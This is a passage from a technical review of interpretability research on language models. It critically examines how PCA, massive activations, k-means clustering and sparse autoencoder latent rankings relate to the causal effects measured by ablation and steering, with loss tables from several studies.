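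Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, states a similar rule and tests what happens when a model keeps only its high-variance directions. The test projects GPT-2's activations at blocks 3 to 8 onto the leading principal directions and discards the rest. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rises steeply:

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
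| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Salfati studies model compression at the company fraQtl AI Research. The experiment used 8,192 tokens to find the directions and only 16 text samples to measure perplexity, so the values are rough. But sampling error can't plausibly explain a 73-fold increase.

The paper's explanation is less convincing than its measurement. Salfati added a little noise along each of the 768 principal directions and found that the output was about equally sensitive to all of them. The paper concludes that importance must be spread broadly over the directions. But if sensitivity is uniform and a few directions hold nearly all the variance, the product of sensitivity and variance is also largest in those few, and keeping only those should have done little harm.

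Salfati also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in one layer that correlate best with another layer. In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions in block 15 that best predicted the last block's output overlapped by 4% with the top 128 principal directions. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure. However, the method rescales the data so that variance hardly matters, which makes a low overlap likely from the start. It also measures only correlation, so it can't show which directions the later blocks use.

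### A few tokens with most of the variance

The projection result makes more sense if a few unusual tokens supply most of the variance. Many language models produce *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early MLP blocks create them, and later attention heads direct much of their attention to those tokens, called *attention sinks*, regardless of the text.

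In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how massive activations affect PCA in ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the first principal component explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. When they refitted PCA without the first token of each text, this share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B.

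Most of the variance in such a model therefore comes from the difference between the first token and all the others. Salfati's eight directions may have captured this difference while discarding most of what distinguishes ordinary tokens from one another. The loss is averaged over all the tokens the model predicts, nearly all of which are ordinary. This explanation combines two separate studies, and nobody has tested it directly, but it would explain why performance collapsed even though the directions captured a high share of the variance.

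### How the reference value decides the verdict

Delisle and Tan then ablated the first component in the middle layer of eight models by replacing its score with either its overall mean or its mean at the same token position. For comparison, they also removed the second component and five random directions, one at a time. The table gives the loss before editing, in nats (natural-logarithm units) per token, and how much each edit changed it.

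| Model | Unedited loss | First component, overall mean | First component, position mean | Second component removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | +0.799 | +0.004 | +0.290 | +0.009 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | +0.223 | +0.079 | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | +0.545 | +0.143 | +0.025 | +0.013 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | +0.411 | +0.303 | +0.078 | +0.001 |
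| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | +2.010 | 0.000 | +0.147 | −0.001 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | +5.865 | +1.859 | −0.003 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | +0.184 | +0.003 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | +0.330 | +0.002 | −0.094 | 0.000 |

Replacing the first component with its overall mean raises Llama's loss from 2.600 to 4.610, which multiplies its perplexity by about seven. Replacing it with its position mean leaves the loss at 2.600. A researcher who ran only one of these ablations would conclude either that the component is essential or that the model doesn't use it, depending on the mean used.

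An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be right. Suppose that every text has 100 tokens, and that the first component's score is 1,000 on the first token and 0 on the rest. The overall mean is then 10, so ablating to it removes 99% of the first token's score, which later attention heads rely on. The position mean is 1,000 at the first position and 0 at every other, so ablating to it changes nothing. The model depends on the score being large on the first token, even though the score carries no information about the text.

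In Qwen, the first component still holds 99.7% of the variance after the first token of each text is left out, so large scores must also occur at other positions. Suppose one later token in each text also has a score of 1,000, but its position varies. If perhaps one text in a hundred has it at position 40, the position mean there is 10. Ablating to the position mean then replaces the large score with 10 in that text and gives the same score of 10 to the other texts. This probably explains why Qwen's loss still rises from 2.578 to 4.437 with the position mean, compared with 8.443 with the overall mean. The share of variance outside the first position is an imperfect guide to how much the position mean helps, however. In Pythia-1.4B it is 92%, yet the position mean avoids about three quarters of the damage.

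Even in Qwen, the rise under the position mean doesn't prove that the model uses information in the score. If a score is always either very large or near zero, its mean can fall in between, at a value the later layers rarely receive, and part of the damage may be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

The other columns show how poorly variance predicts effect. Removing the second component raises the loss by 0.29 in GPT-2 but lowers it by 0.09 in Gemma-2-9B. Removing a random direction is a much smaller edit than removing the first component, so its small effect on the loss is weak evidence that the first component is special. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the first component has about 740 times the variance of an average random direction, but ablating it raises the loss only about 90 times as much. By this rough calculation, the output is less sensitive per unit of variance to the first component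 than to a random direction.

The site of the edit also matters here. Delisle and Tan removed the first component's direction from the output of an early MLP block in Llama, and the loss rose from 2.600 to 10.910. When they restored the component's normal score at the middle layer, the loss was still 10.819. The layers in between evidently depended on the component's large value. An experiment that edited only the middle layer, using position means, would not have shown this.

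### Latents that share out the first component

Massive activations also distort causal rankings of SAE latents. For each model, Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. Each SAE kept the 64 largest scores per token. They ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose when each was set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. They counted a latent as reproducible if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent from another run.

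In five of the models, only 4% to 13% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary. This is the opposite of what we would expect, because the model and the data should determine important latents more tightly than others.

This happens because an SAE can build the first component in many equally good ways. Suppose an activation is (12, 0, 0), with the first coordinate along the first component. One run might learn the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) and give each a score of 10. The scaled directions add up to (12, 0, 0) because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which give the same sum with the same scores. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active latents, so the training objective does not favor either. But directions from different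 runs have a cosine of only 0.36, so none of them counts as reproducible.

Setting the first latent of the first pair to zero changes the reconstruction to (6, −8, 0). This removes half of the first component and adds −8 to the second coordinate, which was zero in the original activation. If the later layers are sensitive to that coordinate, the loss rises sharply. Removing both latents would leave the second coordinate at zero.

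Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each of the top 50 latents into a part along the first component and a perpendicular part, to find out which one raises the loss when removed. In GPT-2, the increases in loss from ablating the latents one at a time add up to 4.83. Removing only the perpendicular parts gives 4.71, and removing only the parts along the first component gives 0.06. So nearly all of the measured importance comes from breaking the cancellation.

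In Qwen the single ablations give similar results, with 5.07 for the perpendicular parts and 0.28 for the parts along the first component. When Delisle and Tan ablated all 50 latents together, the order reversed, and removing the perpendicular parts raised the loss by 1.98, compared with 4.43 for the parts along the first component. The single ablations had mostly measured an imbalance that disappears when all the latents are ablated together.

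Delisle and Tan call these latents *tiles*. They make up about 1% of each dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recur between runs, but they account for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation damage. The problem is small outside the top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation of 0.11 to 0.19.

A tile counts as used under the definition given earlier, but its large effect shows only that removing one of several cancelling vectors disrupts the model. It doesn't show that the model computes anything along the tile's direction. Retraining the dictionary on the same model would also produce different tiles, with different directions and scores, so a causal ranking can reflect the dictionary more than the model.

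The tiles at the top of the ranking also seem to have no clear meaning. In the same five models, Delisle and Tan had one language model describe the top 100 latents and another use the descriptions to predict when each latent fires. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.59 to 0.67 when the two language models swapped roles.

### Which methods produce the problem

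These SAEs limit the number of active latents, regardless of how large their scores are. The standard penalty λ‖z‖₁ instead grows with the scores. The two tiles in the example have a total score of 20, while a single latent pointing along the first component would have a score of only 12, so its penalty is smaller. With this penalty in place of the limit of 64, between 95% and 100% of the top 50 latents recurred in every model.

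Adding a small penalty of this kind to the original design also worked. In GPT-2, it raised the share of top latents that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The share rose because the penalty made different runs find similar tiles, not because one aligned latent replaced them. Latents partly aligned with the first component increased from 65 to about 1,300 per dictionary and still made up 73% of the top 50.

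The choice of intervention also affects how reproducible the rankings are. Ranking GPT-2's latents by mean ablation or by gradient-based attribution gave almost equally irreproducible results. But when Delisle and Tan replaced each nonzero score with another nonzero score of the same latent, 83% of the top 50 recurred. If tiles fire at similar strengths whenever a massive activation appears, such a replacement would leave most of the cancellation in place. In Pythia-1.4B, the figure was only 27.5%, so the method doesn't reliably make rankings reproducible.

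### Removing the first component from the ranking

Delisle and Tan propose two corrections. In the first, which they call *bypass*, they subtract the first component from every activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. In the second, which needs no retraining, they drop from the ranking every latent whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with the first component. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of latents. The table shows the percentage of latents that recur in another run.

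| Model | First component's share of variance | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned latents dropped | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
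| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Two results support the diagnosis. The two Gemma models, which have the least dominant first components, never had the problem. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component holds only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top latents recur without any correction.

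The latents in the corrected rankings have much smaller effects. In GPT-2, ablating one of the top 50 latents raises the loss by 0.097 on average in the original ranking, and by 0.013 when the aligned latents are dropped. Most of the measured importance in the original ranking therefore came from the aligned latents.

Latents that recur between runs could still be useless, so Delisle and Tan also tested the rankings on a task. They selected five latents from each top 50 and patched them between sentences with singular and plural subjects, to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". A patch succeeded if it switched the preference without responding to a change in some other noun. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. It rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% after dropping the aligned latents, and to 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0% with bypass. In Pythia-160M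 it was zero under every ranking. The correction helps, but a ranking made on general text is still a poor way to find latents for a particular task.

Bypass also improves the SAE itself, mainly in Qwen. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.115 without bypass and by 0.065 with it. In the other models the improvement is between 1% and 11%.

The first component also inflates the usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Qwen's SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance, but only 0.11% of the variance lies outside the first component, and the SAEs miss a third of that. The effect varies across public dictionaries. Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained share outside the first component by the overall unexplained share, and found a typical ratio of 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and at most 1.05 for Llama Scope, the original Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2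 dictionaries. The makers of those last three normalise the activations or leave out special tokens, which removes most of the massive activations' influence.

### Why k-means inherits the same bias

Clusters might seem to avoid a problem with principal components, but k-means and PCA are closely related. Let xᵢ be the activations after subtracting their mean, μₖ the centroid of cluster k, nₖ its number of members, and c(i) the cluster of activation i. The total squared length of the activations splits into a part within clusters and a part between them:

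$$\sum_i \|x_i\|^2 = \sum_i \|x_i - \mu_{c(i)}\|^2 + \sum_k n_k \|\mu_k\|^2$$

The left side is fixed, so when k-means minimises the first term on the right, it maximises the second. The K centroids, weighted by cluster size, add up to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. The between-cluster term can't exceed the variance of the data within that span, and no span of K − 1 dimensions holds more variance than the first K − 1 principal directions. With n activations, and λⱼ the variance along principal direction j, this gives

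$$\sum_k n_k \|\mu_k\|^2 \;\le\; n\,(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{K-1})$$

PCA in effect solves a looser version of the k-means problem, in which an activation's membership in a cluster can be any real number instead of yes or no. When the clusters are tight and far apart, their centroids lie close to the space spanned by the leading principal components. If there are only two such clusters, the line between their centroids is nearly parallel to the first component.

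So massive activations can distort k-means just as easily. Suppose 99 of 100 activations divide evenly into two topics whose centres are 20 apart, and the remaining one is a massive activation 1,000 away from the rest. Putting the massive activation in its own cluster reduces the within-cluster term by about 990,000, while separating the topics reduces it by only about 9,900. With K = 2, the algorithm therefore puts the massive activation in one cluster and both topics in the other. Steering along the line between the two centroids would then mostly change the size of the massive activation.

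### What can be changed about a cluster

Researchers can replace the score of a principal direction or a latent, but a cluster has only a centroid and a list of members, so they have to choose what to edit.

One option is to add the difference between two centroids, μ_b − μ_a, to an activation in cluster a, which preserves how that activation differs from others in the cluster. This tests the effect of that direction, but it doesn't show that the model treats the two groups as separate categories, since steering would have the same effect if activations varied smoothly along the direction.

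Cluster membership is harder to intervene on, because many different edits change it. If two centroids lie at 0 and 10 on a line, an activation at 4 belongs to the first cluster. Adding 1.5 moves it to 5.5, in the second cluster, and adding the full displacement of 10 moves it to 14, also in the second. A model that responds smoothly to position would barely react to the smaller edit, whereas one that depended on membership would react to both in the same way. Comparing small edits that cross the boundary with equally small edits that don't is therefore a better test of membership than a single large displacement. Replacing the activation with a real member of the other cluster avoids unnatural values, but it also changes everything else about the activation.

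The third option is to ablate or scale a cluster's latents as a group. This is possible when each cluster comes with a set of latents, either because the researcher clustered latents or because certain latents mark the cluster's members.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe a case where it is clear what the centroids should represent. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden sources, such as rolls of a die with unknown bias. A *task vector* is the average activation for one source after a long sequence, minus the average over all sources. When the context is long enough, they model the activation as a sum of three parts:

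$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here μₜ is the overall mean at position t, θ_z is the task vector for source z, and ν is a vector for the current token. If this holds, class means, linear probes and PCA all recover the same task vectors, as long as PCA compares only activations with the same current token. If activations vary more with the token than with the source, PCA or k-means on the pooled activations will separate them by token first.

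On shorter sequences from sources seen in training, the activation is a weighted average of task vectors, and the weights approximate the probability of each source given the rolls so far. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for source 1, with task vector θ₁, and 0.4 for source 2, with task vector θ₂. A clustering algorithm would assign the activation to source 1 and lose the uncertainty. Adding the full displacement θ₂ − θ₁ would change the weights to −0.4 and 1.4, which can't be probabilities. Adding 0.6 times the displacement would give exactly θ₂.

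Yan and colleagues also prove that two more transformer blocks could turn such weights into the best possible prediction. The information is therefore in a usable form, but the proof doesn't show that a trained model's later blocks use it that way.

### Clusters tested by steering

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for similar mixtures in Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson grouped 16,384 SAE latents by their decoder directions and searched for groups whose combined contributions fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Each corner would stand for a pure state and each interior point for a mixture. Thirteen groups looked promising. As a control, Levinson also divided the latents into random groups and kept the three that passed the same screening.

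Levinson then steered the model from one corner towards another and had a language model judge whether the text matched the target corner's description. Eight of the thirteen groups had descriptions reliable enough for this test. Their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419, and the three random groups scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358. Only one real group, whose corners seem to correspond to first, second and third person, scored higher than the best random group. However, the judge couldn't recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text.

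This is weak evidence that the group is special. If all eleven scores came from the same distribution, one of the eight real groups would have the highest score 8 times in 11. The case is somewhat stronger because the same group passed a separate test, in which an activation's position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single latent did. But it passed only near the corners, and the claim that the model represents mixtures depends on results from the interior.

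The two groups that did best on the prediction test, both near the corners and in the interior, were never steered because their descriptions were too unreliable. The evidence for these groups is only correlational.

In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) clustered a model's possible answers instead of its activations. They sampled 500 answers per question from Qwen3-8B and described each answer by its meaning and by an attribution vector, which estimates how much each latent active on the question contributed to the answer. The latents came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Their algorithm groups answers that are similar in both meaning and attribution.

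To test a cluster, they took its most central answer, chose the 5 or 10 latents with the largest attributions, and scaled their scores up or down. A strength of −1 sets the scores of latents that favour the answer to zero, and +1 doubles them. They measured how the logits of the cluster's answers changed relative to the average over the vocabulary. The ranges cover nine settings of the clustering algorithm.

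| Source of the latents | Rank correlation of strength and effect | Change at −1 | Change at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central answer, clusters by meaning and attribution | 0.20 to 0.35 | −2.16 to −0.91 | 0.28 to 0.63 |
| Random answer from the same clusters | 0.10 to 0.22 | −1.38 to −0.92 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Central answer, k-means clusters by meaning only | −0.13 to 0.05 | −0.84 to 0.01 | −0.87 to −0.44 |

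The latents from the central answer work best, which suggests that answers in the same cluster depend partly on the same latents. For clusters based on meaning alone, the logits fall even when the latents are scaled up. But the correlations are modest, and we should expect some success because the method selects latents for their estimated effect on one of the cluster's own answers. The score also doesn't compare clusters with one another, so an edit that raised the logits of every plausible answer would count as a success for each cluster.

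In another part of the paper, Cho and colleagues describe clusters without intervening on them. They asked the model who sang a certain song, sampled 500 answers, and divided them into three, five and nine clusters. The clusters differed mainly in style, such as whether the answer named a solo artist or listed the members of a band. For each cluster, they took the 100 latents with the most distinctive attributions. Most pairs of clusters at the same level shared fewer than half of these latents, while a cluster often shared more than 60% with the larger cluster it had split from. They conclude that the splits "activate genuinely distinct neural pathways".

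The overlaps can't show that the clusters have distinct pathways. The algorithm formed the clusters from the same attributions, and the researchers subtracted the average over clusters before comparing them, so the remaining attributions were bound to differ. The figures do show that the answers fall into groups with different attribution profiles, and that finer groups resemble the coarser ones they came from. To show distinct pathways, the researchers would have to ablate one cluster's latents and find that its answers become less likely but the other clusters' answers don't.

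## Dictionary latents: activation against effect

Researchers usually trust an SAE latent because its direction matches a known feature, it fires on the right texts, or its label predicts when it fires. All three are evidence about activations. In a toy model with known features, a researcher can check how often a latent that meets these criteria also has the expected effect.

### Matching a true feature

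Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network that compresses 32 input features into eight numbers and then rebuilds them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so the true directions are known exactly. Each feature is zero on 95% of inputs, and the loss gives more weight to errors on more important features. The trained network drops the ten least important features and represents the other 22.

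Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on h. For each of the 22 features, he found the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with the feature. An SAE counts as recovering a feature if this value is at least 0.90.

To test a match, Bal presents inputs in which only feature i is active and sets the matched latent to zero. The *ablation specificity* compares the fall in feature i's output with the average movement of the other n − 1 outputs:

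$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat x_i - \hat x_i'\right]}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}\left|\hat x_j - \hat x_j'\right|}$$

Here x̂′ is the output after the ablation. If the target falls by 0.5 and the others move by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means the ablation affects the target about as much as it affects the others on average.

Bal compared two SAEs. The better one, which keeps 4 latents active per input, recovered all 22 features and had a median specificity of 169. The other keeps 13 active, which is too many for such sparse data. SAEs with that setting recovered only about 11% of the features, and this one's median specificity was exactly zero. Across both SAEs, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of the specificity was 0.657. This figure presumably leaves out latents with zero specificity, because zero has no logarithm.

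In the weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired in 500 trials with their feature present, so setting them to zero changed nothing. Bal's abstract describes these 17 as 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar, but only one of them passed it, with a cosine of 0.92. The other 16 were poor matches, which a researcher using the bar would have rejected.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with a fully reproducible procedure and repeated the audit. The weak SAE now recovered 18 features, 3 of which had inert latents. The better one recovered 22, and 2 of those had inert latents. For latents that fired, the correlation between cosine and log specificity was 0.471 in the weak SAE and 0.859 in the better one.

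Bal attributes the changed counts to the new weights. But recovery rose from 11% to 82%, far more than the variation Bal had found between training runs (a standard deviation of 6 percentage points), so the second weak SAE was evidently a much better dictionary. The re-audit's rates, 9% and 17%, are the better guide to how often a close geometric match fails in this toy model.

### Two features that share one latent

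The five inert latents in the re-audit all have the same explanation. When a network has more features than dimensions, it can store two of them in opposite directions. Suppose feature A points along (1, 0), feature B points along (−1, 0), and a latent has the decoder direction (1, 0). The latent's cosine with B is −1, which counts as a perfect match if the sign is ignored. But an SAE's scores can't be negative, so the latent fires for A and never for B.

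In the better SAE, for example, one latent matched two features with opposite directions. It fired every time for the first, with a specificity of 535, but never for the second, even though its absolute cosine similarity with the second was 0.9997.

Bal concludes that better training can't remove this kind of failure, because a better SAE learns the shared line more precisely. A simpler remedy is to keep the sign when matching. The second feature would then not match this latent, and the researcher would look for another latent that does. If the SAE reconstructs that feature at all, it must use other latents, which the audit doesn't cover.

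Setting the shared latent to a negative score raised the second feature's output, with a specificity of 310. Bal therefore distinguishes *read-inert* latents, which don't fire when the feature is present, from *write-inert* ones, whose direction has no effect on the feature. A read-inert latent is useless for monitoring but may still work for steering. In these cases, though, steering requires a negative score, which the encoder can never produce.

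Bal also ran the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true directions there are unknown, so he used the difference between mean activations instead and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of their latents was inert. This result is compatible with a true rate of inert latents anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%. The median specificity was only 1.63, so even the latents that fired affected their own concept little more than the others.

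### Latents that follow a grammar

A latent can also fire in exactly the right places and still have no effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found such latents in two-block transformers trained on artificial languages. One language is arithmetic in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its arguments, as in "+ 3 4". To write it correctly, a model has to track how many expressions are still missing (one after "+ 3", for example).

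One latent in an SAE on the first block's output fired exactly when one more expression was needed. If the model used this latent as its counter, a high activation should have made it stop after one more expression. Menon and colleagues fixed the activation at its largest natural value, at the negative of that value, and at zero. On the four prompts they print, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model produced the correct number of expressions every time.

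They found the same result in a small fragment of English. One latent fired only on adjectives, which always precede a noun in this grammar, so changing its score should have changed how often nouns followed. They set the score at every token to a range of values, from the negative to the positive maximum, and the mix of parts of speech stayed the same.

During these tests, the second block received the SAE's reconstruction without the error term. In the best setting for the arithmetic language, over 99% of the model's output was still valid with such a reconstruction. Either other latents encoded the count, or the second block recomputed it from the tokens. Menon and colleagues didn't ablate groups of latents, which could have helped to decide between these explanations.

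They instead changed how they trained the SAE. For two tokens in the same sequence, let l₁ and l₂ be their lists of latent scores, and let g be the rest of the model, including the decoder. The added loss is

$$\left\| \, g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2) - \big(\lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\big) \right\|^2$$

with λ chosen at random between 0 and 1. It rewards latents whose scores change the output smoothly and predictably. With this loss, latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs did shift the parts of speech that followed, although the sentences quickly became ungrammatical as the shift grew.

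The loss is zero if g is linear, so it favours latents with a nearly linear effect on the output. In this grammar, what can follow a noun depends on its place in the sentence, unlike what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb, and the model needs attention to determine it. Menon and colleagues suggest that this is why the method found no latents with an effect in the arithmetic and bracket languages, which depend on attention throughout.

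### More latents in a wider dictionary

Nobody has a list of the true features of a pretrained language model, so researchers count latents by their estimated effects. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, ask whether a wider dictionary contains proportionally more latents that affect the model. They use seven public SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which range from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents but have about the same number active per token.

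They used attribution to estimate each latent's effect on a loss, then averaged the absolute values over prompts. They set the threshold for a large effect so that 2% of latents in the smallest SAE exceeded it, and applied the same threshold to all the SAEs.

| Latents in the SAE | Latents above the attribution threshold |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
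| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

Over this 64-fold increase in width, the number of latents that fire at least occasionally grew by a factor of 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number above the threshold grew by a factor of only 4.35. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the layer has a limited number of directions with an effect, and that larger dictionaries gradually exhaust them.

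The first count, 328, is simply 2% of 16,384, so only its growth is informative, and that growth depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold ten times lower, the count grew 21.4 times, faster than the number of firing latents. At 0.3 times the original threshold it grew 12.3 times, and at three and ten times the original it grew 3.1 and 4.4 times. Sarkar and Deka had specified a robustness test in advance, and they report that the result failed it. (An appendix gives ratios of 4.0 to 4.7 for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3.)

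The evidence for a limit is weaker still. Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve that levels off to the last four points in the table and estimated a limit of 1,990 latents, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4,225. A different method gave an interval from 545 to 5,130. The counts show no sign of levelling off, since the last doubling in width raises the count by a factor of 1.87. In another series of public SAEs, which doesn't hold the number of active latents fixed, the count rises from 328 to 28,801. Sarkar and Deka attribute this rise to the extra active latents, which is plausible but means the trend depends on how the SAEs were trained.

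Splitting could produce slow growth even if a wider dictionary lost nothing. Suppose one latent has an attribution of 1.5 times the threshold, and a wider SAE replaces it with two latents of 0.75 each. The total attribution is the same, but the number of latents above the threshold drops from one to zero. Sarkar and Deka think splitting explains the dip at 65,536 latents, although they hadn't saved the decoder directions needed to check.

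They also compared attribution with actual interventions. It agreed well with exact patching, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but poorly with ablation, at 0.36 for zero ablation and 0.19 for mean ablation. The last figure is not distinguishable from zero. The table therefore counts latents with a high attribution, and many of them may not be the ones whose removal changes the output most. (Guo, Li and Chen found much better agreement between attribution and ablation, but for latents they had selected for particular tasks.)

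Another control replaced the trained encoder with a random one, which made nearly all latents fire. The count rose from 328 to 3,040, although the decoder and the language model were unchanged. A low count can therefore occur because latents rarely fire, as well as because their directions have little effect.

Researchers often rank latents by how frequently they fire. Sarkar and Deka compared firing frequency with attribution in 20 SAEs of four designs and found an overall rank correlation of 0.24. The correlation was negative in three designs, between −0.70 and −0.10, so latents that fired rarely tended to have higher attribution. In the fourth design, which keeps the k largest scores, it was 0.74. A frequency ranking may therefore be useful in some SAEs but misleading in others.

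### Latents for a single word

Ablation is a more direct test, and is easiest to interpret when the latent's label is clear. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that stand for one word, such as "triangle" and its variants. (This is a different group from the Cho, Roh and Kim who clustered a model's answers.) They analysed 3.9 million latents from six models and ablated those whose decoder direction clearly pointed towards one token's embedding, which is the model's input vector for that token.

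For each such latent, they set the score to zero wherever the latent was active and measured the change in the logit of its token. For comparison, they ablated other latents of similar strength. The change was significantly more negative for the single-word latents in 178 of 208 layers. The last column of the table gives the share of latents whose token kept a rank no worse than twice its previous rank under the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final matrix to the activation at an earlier layer.

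| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Rank at most doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

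These are counts of layers, and a layer can pass the test even if most of its latents have little effect. Cho and colleagues also report how many latents changed their token's logit by more than 0.1, which changes the odds by about 10%. The share was 58% for numbers, 38% for function words such as "the", 13% for ordinary nouns and for names, and 9% for abbreviations. The average, weighted by the number of latents in each group, is about 15%. So even when a latent's label is a single word, ablating it usually changes that word's logit only slightly.

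The way Cho and colleagues chose the latents should also produce some effect. The Gemma models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to compute logits, so subtracting a vector that points towards a token's embedding tends to lower that token's logit directly. When they repeated the comparison with control directions equally close to an embedding, the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases, so the choice of latents doesn't explain the whole effect.

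The effect grew with depth. For the GemmaScope latents in Gemma-2-2B, the average change in the logit was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. This probably reflects the measurement as much as the latents. In an early layer, a latent for "triangle" mostly marks a word that the model has just read, whereas the logit measures how strongly the model predicts "triangle" as the next word. The model could use the latent heavily to work out what the sentence is about, without any effect on that logit.

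Ablations in early layers disturbed the logit lens readouts at later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as ablations in late layers did. But in a model with 26 layers, a latent in the first quarter has roughly eight times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, so much of the difference could come from summing over more layers.

Cho and colleagues measure the token's rank at the same layer as the ablation, before any later block has run and could compensate. They conclude that LlamaScope latents are "locally redundant" because the rank recovers after the ablation, but a nearly unchanged rank at that layer means only that the latent contributed little to the direct readout. Among 2,872 LlamaScope latents, 69.7% changed the final logit by more than 0.1, compared with an average of about 15%.

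The LlamaScope results come only from Llama and DeepSeek, and the results for the other two families come only from Gemma, so the model may explain the difference between them, although the abstract presents it as a comparison within one model. The comparisons within Gemma are better evidence that the dictionary matters. In Gemma-3-1B, 9 of 26 layers passed with one family and 18 of 25 with the other. When Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of latents by token, the BatchTopK latents also had slightly larger effects. Ablating "the latent for this word" may therefore give different results with two SAEs trained on the same model.

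### Separate by correlation, mixed when steered

A latent that clearly affects its own concept can also affect other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

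The latents were well separated on correlational measures, as most helped to predict only one of the concepts. The main weakness was that each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering with one latent might fail to change its concept but wouldn't change the others.

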